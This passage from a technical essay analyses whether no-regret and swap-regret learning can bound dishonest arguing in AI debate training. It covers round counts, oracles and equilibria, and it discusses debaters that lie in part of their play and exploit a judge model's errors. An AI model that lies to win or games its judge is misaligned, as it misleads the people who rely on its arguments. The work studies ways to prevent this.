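Let $\mu(a)$ be the average payoff of text $a$ under the distribution, and let $b$ be the text with the highest average. The learner chooses $p_t$ before seeing $f_t$, so a remap $\phi$ fixed in advance changes its expected payoff in round $t$ by

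$$\sum_a p_t(a)\,\bigl[\mu(\phi(a))-\mu(a)\bigr]\ \le\ \mu(b)-\sum_a p_t(a)\,\mu(a).$$

The right side is the expected gain from playing $b$ instead. So no remap fixed in advance gains more on average than always playing the best single text, and in this sense expected swap regret is no larger than expected external regret. Making the replacement depend on the learner's chosen text doesn't help, because that choice carries no information about an opponent who doesn't change.

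Swap regret as defined earlier uses the best remap in hindsight, which can also benefit from luck. If fair coins decide every payoff and the learner uses a new text each round, a remap can replace every losing text with one that happened to win that round.

A learner can limit this effect by changing its play rarely. Suppose it picks a new text only after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and always takes the one with the highest total so far. Between changes its play is fixed, so no remap gains more than the best single text for that period. Over a period of $m$ rounds, the expected lead of that text over the learner's is at most

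$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}$$

per round. Half of this allows for the learner's having chosen its text on the evidence of only $m$ earlier rounds, and the other half for the luck of the best text in the new period.

Adding up all the periods gives an expected swap regret of at most about $4.8\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ per round. To reach a target of $\epsilon$, this simple learner needs about 23 times as many rounds as Hedge needs to reach the same target for external regret. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a target of 0.1, it needs about 13 million rounds with full feedback. The number of rounds grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$ rather than exponentially, so the exponential growth comes entirely from opponents whose behaviour changes over time.

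### How closely does self-play resemble the worst case?

In self-play, the opponent changes only because it is learning too. Peng and Rubinstein report that Anagnostides and coauthors used this fact in 2022 to design algorithms whose swap regret falls much faster when all players run them. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret per round is $N/T$, so reaching a target of $\epsilon$ takes about $N/\epsilon$ rounds. With 1,000 actions and a target of 0.01, this is roughly 100,000 rounds, before logarithmic factors and constants, compared with 35 million for Blum and Mansour's reduction.

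These algorithms improve the accuracy but keep the factor of $N$, so they don't help with $10^{5000}$ texts. The lower bounds for learning don't show that self-play must be slow, since the tree opponents follow a schedule that no sensible learner would produce. But another theorem by Anagnostides and colleagues does apply to self-play in the two-player cube games described above. Any method that learns about such a game by looking up payoffs needs a number of look-ups nearly exponential in $d$ to find an equilibrium, under the same limits on accuracy and support. If two learners could reach such an equilibrium quickly by playing each other, simulating them would take fewer look-ups than the theorem allows.

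Unlike those games, debate is zero-sum, so when both debaters learn well, MacQueen's theorem can limit dishonest play even if their swap regret is not low. But some features of debate training resemble the tree. An argument may win until the critic learns to rebut it and then never win again, much like a text that the opponent has passed. A debater that is slow to drop such an argument would have regret that later play could not cancel. The worst case also requires profitable changes on every timescale, however, from a few rounds to all of training. A model that changes only slightly with each update gives its opponent little reason to switch arguments between rounds. New questions change which text is best from round to round, but if they come at random from a fixed pool, they do not make the number of rounds needed grow exponentially.

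Developers could also limit how often the opponent changes by training a debater against a frozen copy of its opponent and replacing the copy only occasionally. Swap regret over the whole of training is at most the average of the swap regrets against each copy, weighted by the number of rounds that copy was used. If each copy stayed in place for 13 million rounds, the learner described above could therefore restart with each new copy and keep its expected swap regret at about 0.1, however much the copies differed. This would still require full feedback and a way to find the best of $10^{5000}$ texts.

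## What would the guarantee cost for a system that writes text?

The number of rounds depends on what the learner counts as one action. Chen and colleagues count each whole text as one action, as in the examples so far. Other choices change both $\ln N$ and the remaps that the guarantee covers.

### What counts as an action?

A language model writes one token at a time, so *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as a series of decisions, where each action is the next token. It adds that if the reward depends only on the finished text, the problem reduces to choosing one whole response per question.

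If each action were a token from a vocabulary of 100,000, Blum and Mansour's reduction would need only about 58 million token choices to bring swap regret down to 0.1. But the remaps would be of the form "wherever you wrote *not*, write *never*", which has little to do with honesty.

If the actions are whole texts, a remap can't depend on the question unless the text reveals it. It can if the actions are deterministic policies, each of which assigns one text to each question. A remap from one policy to another can then correct the answer about one bridge and leave the answer about another unchanged. With $N$ texts and $Q$ questions there are $N^Q$ such policies, so the logarithm of the number of actions is $Q$ times as large.

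A debater who speaks second needs a policy that covers every possible opposing text. Even the logarithm of the number of such policies exceeds $10^{5000}$, and plans for several turns are more numerous.

The action can also be a setting of a neural network's weights, as in the games Dagan and colleagues have in mind. A billion weights of 16 bits each have $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings. The next table shows how many rounds Hedge needs to reach an external regret of 0.1 under each definition of an action.

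| One action | $\ln N$ | Rounds for external regret 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A text of 1,000 tokens | 11,513 | 576,000 |
| A text for each of 1,000 questions | 11.5 million | 576 million |
| A setting of a billion 16-bit weights | 11 billion | 555 billion |
| A reply to each text of 1,000 tokens | $10^{5004}$ | $6\times10^{5005}$ |

Counting weights gives a far smaller number than counting every possible policy for a debater who speaks second, because a network of this size can represent only a tiny fraction of those policies. The guarantee is also narrower, because a remap can lead only to policies that the network can represent, and it depends on which network wrote a text, not on the text itself. The earlier bound on dishonest play would then hold only if, for every network that sometimes lies, some other setting of the weights gives a more honest version of it.

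Ordinary training also scores badly on swap regret when weights are treated as actions. A training run changes the weights at every update and almost never returns to an earlier setting, so a remap can assign the best possible network to each update separately. Swap regret is then the average amount by which those networks would have outscored the trained one. TreeSwap avoids this by playing distributions over weight settings and keeping most of its learners fixed for long stretches.

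### How many debates would TreeSwap need?

TreeSwap's bound on swap regret is $\rho+1/d$, where $\rho$ is the external regret of each learner and $d$ is the number of levels. For a target of $\epsilon$, each learner can have external regret of $\rho=\epsilon-1/d$. With Hedge, the number of rounds is then

$$T=M^d,\qquad M=\frac{\ln N}{2\rho^2}.$$

The earlier count split the target evenly between $\rho$ and $1/d$. Using fewer levels and a smaller $\rho$ takes fewer rounds, because $d$ is the exponent in $T$. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a target of 0.5, the even split gives four levels and $7\times10^{19}$ rounds. With three levels, $\rho=1/6$, $M$ is about 207,000 and $T$ is about $9\times10^{15}$, which would take 24,000 years at a billion debates a day.

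For a target of 0.1, the best choice is 11 levels. This leaves $\rho=1/110$, so $M$ is about 70 million and $T$ is about $2\times10^{86}$. With a billion weights instead of texts, reaching the two targets takes about $8\times10^{33}$ and $10^{152}$ rounds, respectively.

A target of 0.5 is also too loose to be useful in most debates. No remap can yield more than 1 per round, so any debater that wins half of its debates has swap regret of at most 0.5.

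A useful limit on lying requires a much smaller swap regret target. In the earlier example, where honest texts earn 0.2 more than their dishonest versions, holding dishonest play to 5% requires swap regret of 0.01. TreeSwap would need 109 levels and about $10^{1082}$ rounds to reach that target. Blum and Mansour's reduction needs more than $10^{5000}$ rounds for any of these targets, and it needs fewer rounds than TreeSwap only for targets below about 0.0024.

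These numbers are guarantees against every possible opponent, not predictions of how long a real debater would take. A debater could reach low swap regret much sooner if its opponent changed slowly or predictably, or did not change at all, like the fixed opponent discussed earlier.

### Starting from a trained model

Hedge as described so far begins with equal weights, so its first texts are random strings of tokens. A developer would instead start from a model that already writes well. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that this model gives to text $a$, and let Hedge's initial weights be these probabilities.

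The cost of learning then depends on how far the comparison lies from the starting model. The standard measure is relative entropy, also called KL divergence. For a distribution $q$ over texts, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_0)=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

and its unit is the nat. For example, suppose the starting model argues truthfully 10% of the time. Drawing texts from it and discarding the untruthful ones gives a new distribution, the starting model conditioned on arguing truthfully. This makes each truthful text ten times as likely, so the relative entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. It doesn't matter how many truthful texts there are.

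The earlier proof for Hedge needs only one change. The sum of the weights, $W$, now starts at 1. If $G(a)$ is the total payoff of text $a$, then at the end

$$\ln W=\ln\sum_a \pi_0(a)e^{\eta G(a)}\;\ge\;\eta\sum_a q(a)G(a)-\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_0)$$

for every distribution $q$, because the logarithm is concave. As before, $\ln W$ rises in each round by at most $\eta$ times the learner's expected payoff, plus $\eta^2/8$. So the total regret against $q$ is at most

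$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_0)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

*Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version with $\eta T$ in place of $\eta T/8$. With the $\eta T/8$ term, if $q$ lies within $B$ nats of the starting model, the best learning rate gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{B/(2T)}$ per round, which is the old bound with $B$ in place of $\ln N$.

The same substitution works in TreeSwap. Suppose a remap replaces each text $a$ with a draw from a distribution $q_a$, and every $q_a$ lies within $B$ nats of the starting model. While a learner's probabilities stay fixed, its remapped play is a mixture of these distributions. The mixture's relative entropy to the starting model is at most the largest among the $q_a$, so the mixture also lies within $B$ nats. The proof then holds with the best permitted distribution in place of the best single text, and $M$ becomes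 $B/(2\rho^2)$.

| What a remap may lead to | Nats | Target 0.5 | Target 0.3 | Target 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the starting model shows 10% of the time | 2.3 | 74,000 | $2\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{43}$ |
| Behaviour it shows once in a million texts | 13.8 | 15 million | $6\times10^{13}$ | $6\times10^{52}$ |
| One particular fluent text | 1,099 | $8\times10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{21}$ | $10^{75}$ |
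| Any string, from equal initial weights | 11,513 | $9\times10^{15}$ | $3\times10^{25}$ | $2\times10^{86}$ |

The third row assumes that the starting model chooses between three equally likely tokens at every step. Reducing 11,513 nats to 2.3 halves the number of digits in the last column, but the result is still far too large to be practical. Most of its remaining size comes from the accuracy target rather than the vocabulary size or text length, because a target of 0.1 takes more than ten levels with any starting model.

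### What the cheaper guarantee leaves out

The earlier bound on lying used a remap that corrects dishonest texts and leaves honest ones alone. Under the new restriction, a remap must replace the debater's honest texts too. Leaving a text unchanged means replacing it with a distribution that always gives that text, and that distribution is within 2.3 nats of the starting model only if the model already writes that exact text at least 10% of the time.

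Suppose the replacement is the truthful version of the starting model. It gains $g$ on average where the debater lied, but loses $h$ where the debater was honest, because training has improved the debater's honest arguments. If lies make up a share $w$ of its play, the remap gains $gw-h(1-w)$. This is at most $\epsilon$, so

$$w\le\frac{\epsilon+h}{g+h}.$$

With $g=0.2$ and $h=0.1$, a debater with zero regret against this remap can still lie in a third of all play, because its skill at honest argument offsets its lies.

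The figure of 2.3 nats also assumes either a single question or a starting model whose truthfulness carries over from one question to the next. If actions are policies and the starting model's truthfulness is independent across questions, each question requires its own 2.3 nats. Being truthful on 1,000 questions then requires 2,303 nats, and a target of 0.5 takes about $7\times10^{13}$ rounds instead of 74,000. If the learner instead picks one of several characters for the model to play on every question, a truthful character with a probability of 10% requires 2.3 nats in total.

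This suggests making the guarantee much easier to reach by using instructions, rather than whole texts, as the actions. A developer could write ten, such as "argue truthfully" and "exaggerate the evidence", and let the learner choose only between them. Then $N$ is 10, and Blum and Mansour's reduction reaches swap regret of 0.1 in about 1,150 rounds and 0.01 in about 115,000. Full feedback is feasible too, since it means writing and judging ten texts per round. But the guarantee covers only the choice of instruction, so if the model writes dishonest text when told to argue truthfully, no remap can correct it.

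Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, point out that only a tiny fraction of strings are meaningful arguments. They reduce the number of actions in another way, by assuming that an unknown, hidden set of $r$ actions earn more than all the others, whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm begins with one action and repeatedly adds the best replacements for the actions it has found. These replacements always belong to the hidden set, so the algorithm needs to run Blum and Mansour's reduction only on the actions it has found. It takes on the order of $r^3\ln r/\epsilon^2$ rounds to reach swap regret of $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on $N$.

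This works well if $r$ is small. But even with three acceptable tokens at each step, there are about $10^{477}$ fluent texts of 1,000 tokens, and $r^3$ is about $10^{1431}$. The set also includes fluent lies. For it to contain only honest texts, every honest text would have to beat every dishonest one against every opponent. A judge that reliable would already remove most of the difficulty.

### Judging only the submitted text

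All the counts above assume full feedback, which a human judge does not normally provide. Without it, the learner must find good texts by sampling, and the number of samples needed to find a behaviour of probability $p$ is proportional to $1/p$, not $\log(1/p)$. If the starting model shows a behaviour once in a million texts, $\log(1/p)$ is only 13.8 nats, but the judge will see about a million texts before the first example.

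*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies this cost when the learner's reward function is fixed. It defines coverage as the largest ratio, across responses, of the best policy's probability to the starting model's probability. For the truthful version of the starting model in the example, this ratio is 10.

They prove that an algorithm may need at least about as many samples from the model as this ratio, unless a strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting one. It can need far fewer judgements if the rewards depend in a simple way on a few known features of the text. Even then, it has to generate enough texts to find the ones worth judging.

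Clay and colleagues found the same difficulty when they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B started with about a 3.5% probability of producing it, made no progress for 40 training steps, and then learned to produce it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned to. These starting probabilities correspond to surprisals of only 3.4 and 5.3 nats.

The two models differ in more than this probability, but the result was similar when the researchers changed the probability themselves. Models they had first trained to produce the quotation learned quickly, while models they had trained to avoid it failed. They also found that rewarding partial progress, such as a closer resemblance to the quotation, can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. A judge that scores the steps of an argument might help a debater in the same way.

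A developer can get more feedback by using a language model as the judge, because it can score many alternative texts for every debate. It still can't score all $10^{5000}$ texts, and low swap regret would then fit the debater to the judge model's scores, including errors like those the model exploited in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

### Representing and sampling the distribution

A language model represents its distribution over texts through its probabilities for the next token, so it doesn't have to store a separate probability for each text. The difficulty is making the model follow Hedge's updates.

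After $m$ updates, Hedge gives text $a$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)e^{\eta m F(a)}$, where $F(a)$ is the text's average payoff so far. This is exactly the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)F(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi_0),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\eta m}.$$

Developers commonly fine-tune language models towards an objective of this form, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Using ordinary fine-tuning inside TreeSwap therefore assumes that fine-tuning gets close enough to the objective's maximum to keep external regret low.

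In principle, a learner could also sample from Hedge's distribution without any fine-tuning. It would draw a text from the starting model, accept it with probability $e^{\eta m(F(a)-1)}$, and otherwise draw again. In the example with 74,000 rounds, $M$ is 42 and $\eta$ is about 0.66. On average, this takes at most two draws after one update. After 41 updates, the average could be as high as $6\times10^{11}$, but it would be only about ten if a tenth of the starting model's texts earned nearly the maximum.

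Each draw also needs a value for $F(a)$. By its last block, the top learner would have to compare a candidate with what the opponent wrote in about 72,000 earlier rounds, or estimate the average from a sample of them.

Dagan and colleagues note that a large enough random sample of texts can replace the full distribution in the kinds of games for which they prove their results. Suppose the question and the judge are fixed and the opponent can write any of $10^{5000}$ texts. By Hoeffding's inequality, if about 576,000 texts are drawn from the debater's distribution, their average payoff will very probably be at most 0.1 below that of the full distribution against every one of the opponent's texts.

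The learner must keep the same list throughout a block, and the approximation adds at most 0.1 to its swap regret. Using a single text instead of a list would not work, for the same reason that realised swap regret is hard to keep low.

### Training and deploying several models

If its learners are language models, TreeSwap needs $d$ separately updated copies of the model at any time, which means three in the example with 74,000 rounds. The top learner updates every 1,764 rounds, the middle one every 42 rounds and the bottom one every round. The bottom learner returns to the starting model every 42 rounds and the middle one every 1,764. The whole game takes 1,807 separate training runs, most of them very short.

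If the actions are texts and all start with equal weights, the top learner would make its first update only after 43 billion rounds. Until then, a third of the debater's texts would be random strings.

Developers usually release the last version of one model, but the guarantee applies to the mixture of learners, averaged over all rounds. It does not apply to any single learner, as the top learner's poor result in the nine-round example showed.

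A developer could release a system with the same average behaviour by picking a round at random before training starts, saving all $d$ learners at that round, and letting a random one of them write each text. The expected share of dishonest texts, against the opponents met in training, would then equal the average over training. But an average of 5% could mean that one round in twenty gave a mixture that produces only dishonest texts, in which case the developer would have a 5% chance of releasing such a mixture.

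## Can a language model serve as the search oracle these methods need?

Hedge, TreeSwap and the related methods all need a way to find texts that would have done well, and no computer can keep a score for each of $10^{5000}$ texts. In *AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (later retitled *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*), Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose leaving this search to a powerful AI system. They model the AI as an oracle, a procedure that answers one kind of question in a single step, and ask how well a debater could learn by consulting it.

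### The pure oracle and its limits

A pure optimisation oracle takes a list of the opponent's past moves and returns the text that would have earned the most in total against those moves. This oracle is enough if the opponent never changes. In that case, the simple learner described earlier changes its text so rarely that it would call the oracle only 24 times in 13 million rounds.

A learner that always plays the oracle's answer can lose every round against a changing opponent, because the opponent can predict that answer and choose a move that beats it, as in Hartline's argument about learners that never randomise.

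More elaborate ways of using the oracle help only to a limited extent. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) proves that no algorithm can guarantee an external regret below 1/16 in much less than $\sqrt N$ steps of computation, even if each oracle call takes one step. It also gives an algorithm that needs $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. With $10^{5000}$ texts, $\sqrt N$ is $10^{2500}$.

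The proof uses a game in which each text is a string of bits with a whole-number strength, and the stronger of two texts wins. Changing the right bit makes a text stronger, unless it is already the strongest. When both players choose the strongest text, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether its strength is even or odd, so two players with low regret would reveal which it is.

If a set of texts leaves out the strongest one, any text stronger than everything in the set is a perfect reply to it. The oracle can therefore always return a text that differs by a single bit from one in the set. Trying every one-bit change would reveal at least as much, and earlier work by Aldous and Aaronson shows that this kind of search takes about $\sqrt N$ steps in the worst case.

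Learning can still be too slow when similar texts earn similar payoffs. Hazan and Koren show that when actions lie in a $d$-dimensional space and payoffs change only gradually across it, the time needed can still grow like $2^{d/2}$. Linear structure does help. If a judge scored a text by adding up points for a few known features, a learner could randomise the weights of those features and still use a pure oracle.

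### Adding noise

A smooth optimisation oracle adds a random bonus to every text's total before it picks the largest. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, an algorithm Kalai and Vempala analysed in 2005, plays the oracle's answer in each round, with fresh bonuses every time. The bonuses stop the opponent from predicting the next text. Over a long game they are small compared with the totals, so the oracle still picks good texts.

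With one kind of noise, this algorithm is the same as Hedge. Let $G(a)$ be the total payoff of text $a$ so far. Multiply it by the learning rate $\eta$ and add a Gumbel bonus, which is $-\ln(-\ln u)$ for a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each text. The probability that text $a$ has the largest result is then

$$\frac{e^{\eta G(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta G(b)}},$$

which is exactly the probability Hedge gives it. One call to the smooth oracle therefore draws a text from Hedge's distribution without listing any others, and each of the 576,000 rounds in the earlier example takes one call.

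The game of text strengths shows why the noise helps so much. Suppose the opponent has played the same text many times. All stronger texts have the same total, so the bonuses lead the oracle to return one of them at random, which rules out half of the remaining candidates on average. Repeating this step finds the strongest of $10^{5000}$ texts in about 11,500 calls on average, instead of $10^{2500}$ steps. But the smooth oracle is a much stronger assumption than the pure one, because it has to find the best of $10^{5000}$ independent random bonuses as well as the best payoffs.

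### The algorithm of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues use the same idea to choose among remaps. The options are every remap that replaces one text with another, and every constant remap, which replaces all texts with a single one. Each round has four steps.

1. Call the oracle $S$ times, with fresh noise on every remap each time. Each call returns the remap that would have earned the most on the debater's past play, after adding the noise.
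2. Average the $S$ remaps into one random remap that applies each of them with probability $1/S$.
3. Find a distribution over the texts named in these remaps that the averaged remap leaves almost unchanged.
4. Play this distribution, and work out what each remap would have earned on it.

For example, suppose $S$ is 3, and two calls return "replace L with T" while one returns "replace T with L". The averaged remap moves a third of T's probability to L and two thirds of L's to T. The two flows balance when T has probability 2/3 and L has 1/3, so the debater plays these probabilities.

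Step 3 is manageable because $S$ remaps involve at most $2S$ texts. All other texts get probability zero, so the balance is a linear programme in at most $2S$ unknowns. Without sampling, the average would include every remap, and the programme would have $10^{5000}$ unknowns.

The guarantee works much like that of Stoltz and Lugosi's reduction. Applying the averaged remap hardly changes the debater's play, so the debater earns almost exactly what they would earn by applying it. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader ensures that they would not have earned much more by applying any single remap throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude that total internal and external regret over $T$ rounds are both at most on the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, and that the running time per round is polynomial in $T$ and does not depend on $N$.

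This still takes a lot of computation. By the earlier count, reaching an internal regret of 0.1 takes up to 1.15 million rounds. Chen and colleagues set $S$ to $T\ln(T/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, so $\delta=0.01$ means about 21 million oracle calls in every round.

The proof requires more calls than this. It bounds the sampling error as if the play used to evaluate the sampled remaps did not depend on them, but step 3 computes that play from those remaps. Bounding the error for every text at once closes this gap but requires more than a thousand times as many calls for the same precision.

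### Why this is not low swap regret

A debater can have low internal regret and high swap regret, as in the example of the lie with 1,000 phrasings. Lu, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Sparsity-Based Interpolation of External, Internal and Swap Regret*, note that a remap that changes $k$ actions gains at most $k$ times the internal regret. Correcting the lie in every phrasing is a remap with $k=1{,}000$. This bound limits the gain to 0.1 only if internal regret is at most 0.0001, which takes a million times as many rounds to reach as 0.1. Their algorithm limits the total gain over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt{kT}$ rather than $k\sqrt T$, so it needs about a thousand times as many rounds instead of a million, up to logarithmic factors.

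The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper allowed even the random strings described earlier, because it had no constant remaps and its balancing step could spread all the probability evenly over the strings not named in the remaps. The later version prevents this by adding the constant remaps and restricting play to the named texts.

Chen and colleagues do obtain low swap regret in one special game. In it, $r$ relevant texts always earn at least 1, and all others earn at most a small amount $\gamma$. Total swap regret is then at most

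$$2\gamma T+O\!\left(r\sqrt{T\ln N}\right).$$

They argue that low external regret keeps most of the play on the relevant texts, and that because there are only $r$ such texts, low internal regret implies low swap regret.

Low external regret alone gives a better bound here. Some fixed text earns at least 1 in every round, so the debater's average payoff is at least 1 minus its per-round external regret. Payoffs never exceed $1+\gamma$, so no remap can average more than that. Per-round swap regret is therefore at most $\gamma$ plus per-round external regret, a bound that doesn't depend on $r$.

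The guarantee for the special game also keeps the debater only from writing irrelevant texts, not from telling lies that are relevant to the question. Two relevant texts differ in payoff by at most $\gamma$, so correcting a relevant lie gains at most $\gamma$. The accuracy target can't be below $\gamma$ under either bound, so the earlier limit $\epsilon/g$ on dishonest play is at least 100% for these lies.

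Chen and colleagues argue that external regret is enough for debate, because in zero-sum games all coarse correlated and correlated equilibria are Nash equilibria. That claim about equilibria is not quite right. The earlier debaters who cycled through truth, falsehood and hedge were in a coarse correlated equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium. Correlated equilibria can differ from Nash equilibria too. If the judge scored every debate a draw, any pattern of joint play would be a correlated equilibrium, including one in which both debaters always lie in the same rounds. The earlier result about each player's overall frequencies does hold, and Hazan and Koren also prove it.

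### The debate experiment

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise improves debates between language models. They drew 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read and quote the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played all three roles.

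A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge could vote or ask for more, and it gave a probability for each answer, which served as the debaters' reward. The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Control.** The debaters always wrote the most likely next token.
- **Reward noise.** Each debater saw the judge's probabilities with random noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
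- **Sampling.** The debaters drew their tokens at random, at a temperature of 0.8.
- **Combined.** The researchers used both kinds of noise.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control. The combined condition did best (one-tailed p = 0.045). The judge also failed less often to choose an answer (p = 0.035).

This is weak evidence. With 100 questions, a p-value of 0.045 corresponds to a rise of about 12 percentage points if accuracy is near 50%. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, and correcting for three noisy conditions would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The verdicts were also unstable. On one published question, about why an article lists so many prices, the judge chose one answer in the control condition and the other when the debaters saw noisy rewards.

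A simpler explanation for any benefit is that random sampling may just make the debaters less repetitive. In the published control transcript, both debaters repeat the same quotation round after round.

The experiment doesn't test the theory, because the researchers didn't train the models or measure regret, and the debaters didn't learn from one debate to the next. It doesn't measure the debaters' honesty either, because the researchers assigned the answers and one debater always had to defend a false one. In a December 2023 talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan said that the algorithm was "not yet practical" but that its use of randomness might improve debates.

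### How well can a language model find a best reply?

Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers have begun to use them as oracles in games. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) surveys several such studies. The clearest test of a model as a best-reply oracle is *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026). Hennes, Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that beats a mixture of earlier programs, added the new program to the earlier ones, computed a new equilibrium mixture, and repeated this 20 times. The games were 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards.

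The researchers then played the final mixtures against a set of test opponents. The table shows how many points each mixture lost, on average, to the opponent that beat it by the most.

| How the oracle searched | Rock-paper-scissors | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by the language model | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Up to ten revisions after losing | 31.6 | 9.8 |
| Evolutionary search with many revisions | 25.2 | 4.4 |
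| Reinforcement learning, no language model | 423.2 | 58.4 |

More search gave better results, although the difference between the second and third rows for rock-paper-scissors is within the variation between runs. When the model had to write its rock-paper-scissors programs without information about the opponents, the worst loss rose to 614 points. Hennes and colleagues could score each program with little compute by running it, but to score a candidate text, a debater needs a judgement of it against every past move the score should account for.

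Even a good approximate oracle can fail against an opponent that exploits its errors. Suppose the oracle goes down a fixed list and returns the first text whose total is within 5% of the best. The opponent can make that text and all earlier ones lose while the later ones win. Once the returned text falls more than 5% behind, the oracle moves to the next one, and the opponent does the same again. The debater earns almost nothing, although the last text on the list wins every round. A list of about 135 texts is enough for this to continue while the game grows a thousandfold in length. Adding random bonuses to the totals doesn't prevent it, because in a long game the bonuses are much smaller than 5% of the total.

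Against an opponent that doesn't change, a debater using the same oracle would lose only about 5%. So how much error a debater can tolerate depends on whether its opponent can learn to predict the oracle's mistakes, which is a real possibility when the opponent is a copy of the same model.

### Can a model put noise on every text?

A computer can assign a random bonus to any string on demand, for example with a hash function. Finding the string with the best combination of payoff and bonus is much harder, because the bonuses have no pattern to guide the search. With $10^{5000}$ texts, the largest Gumbel bonus is about 11,500, which at Hedge's learning rate of 0.4 is equivalent to about 28,800 winning rounds. The largest bonus found by searching a billion texts would be only about 21, equivalent to 53 winning rounds. Early in the game, a smooth oracle's correct answer is therefore almost always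 a meaningless string that no language model would produce.

Starting Hedge from a trained model, as described earlier, avoids this problem. If we add the logarithm of the model's probability for each text to that text's score, and then add the Gumbel bonus, the oracle's answer is a draw from that version of Hedge. Ordinary sampling already has this form, since drawing a token at temperature 1 is equivalent to adding a Gumbel bonus to every token's log-probability and picking the token with the largest total.

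A language model could therefore act as a smooth oracle for external regret just by writing a text, if training had raised the log-probability of every text in proportion to its total payoff. In the sampling condition of Chen and colleagues' experiment, the debaters wrote with random sampling but without this training, so the accumulated payoffs of past debates did not affect what they wrote.

Training may not be enough either. Foster and colleagues show that, for a simple class of models, a learner that explores only by sampling from the policies it trains needs either many judgements or a lot of computation, even if its starting model often produces good responses. Their algorithm avoids both by also searching through extra samples from the starting model.

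### Can it search for remaps?

Low external regret requires a search over texts, but Chen and colleagues' algorithm searches over pairs of texts, of which there are about $10^{10000}$. In the first round all totals are equal, so the choice depends only on the noise, and nearly every remap the algorithm picks replaces one meaningless string with another. With single texts, a developer can fix this by sampling from a trained model. Sampling alone isn't enough for pairs, because an ordinary language model gives probabilities to texts, not to replacements.

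Buzaglo and colleagues use a more natural search. For each text the debater has played, their algorithm queries a pure oracle for the text that would have earned the most in its place, giving more weight to rounds in which the debater was more likely to play the original. A language model could attempt this by reading the debates in which an argument appeared and proposing a better one. Only the part of the algorithm that controls external regret needs noise. Payoffs within their hidden set of good texts can also differ by any fixed amount below 1, whereas the bound of Chen and colleagues is useful only if $\gamma$ is close to zero.

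As published, however, the algorithm looks for new texts only in the first $\log T$ rounds, about 14 in a game of a million rounds. Suppose two texts, A and B, are in the hidden set, and A earns more until the search stops. If the opponent then changes so that B earns more, the basic version of the algorithm keeps playing A for the rest of the game, and its regret stays high. Searching throughout the game fixes this and uses few extra rounds, because there are at most $r$ texts to find.

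*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) uses a different oracle, a separation oracle, which takes a point and either confirms that it belongs to a given convex set or returns a plane that separates the point from the set. With such oracles for both players' strategy sets, a learner can efficiently minimise profile swap regret, a version of swap regret. This method suits games whose strategies have a compact geometric description. A distribution over texts, written out directly, has one coordinate for each of the $10^{5000}$ texts, so a debater would first need a much smaller description of its options.

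## Can the guarantee be kept for a limited set of remaps?

Almost all of the $N^N$ remaps of texts replace meaningless strings with other meaningless strings, so they don't matter to a developer who worries about lying. A natural way to make the guarantee easier to achieve is to choose a smaller set of remaps in advance and require low regret only against those.

For a set $\Phi$ of remaps, $\Phi$-regret is

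$$\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a} p_t(a)\,\bigl[f_t(\phi(a))-f_t(a)\bigr].$$

Greenwald and Jafari defined regret in this general form in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*. It is external regret when $\Phi$ contains only the constant remaps, and swap regret when $\Phi$ contains every remap. Each choice of $\Phi$ also has its own kind of equilibrium. Hazan and Kale prove in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms, and Convergence to Equilibria* that if every player has $\Phi$-regret of at most $\epsilon$, then no remap in $\Phi$ would gain any player more than $\epsilon$ on the record of play.

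### Learning which remap to apply

Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, give a general method for keeping $\Phi$-regret low. Each round has three steps.

1. A learner with low external regret, such as Hedge, chooses probabilities over the remaps in $\Phi$. Together they define a mixed remap $\phi_t$, which applies each remap with its probability.
2. The player finds a fixed point of $\phi_t$, which is a strategy $p_t$ that $\phi_t$ leaves unchanged, and plays it.
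3. The learner credits each remap with the payoff it would have earned if the player had applied it to $p_t$.

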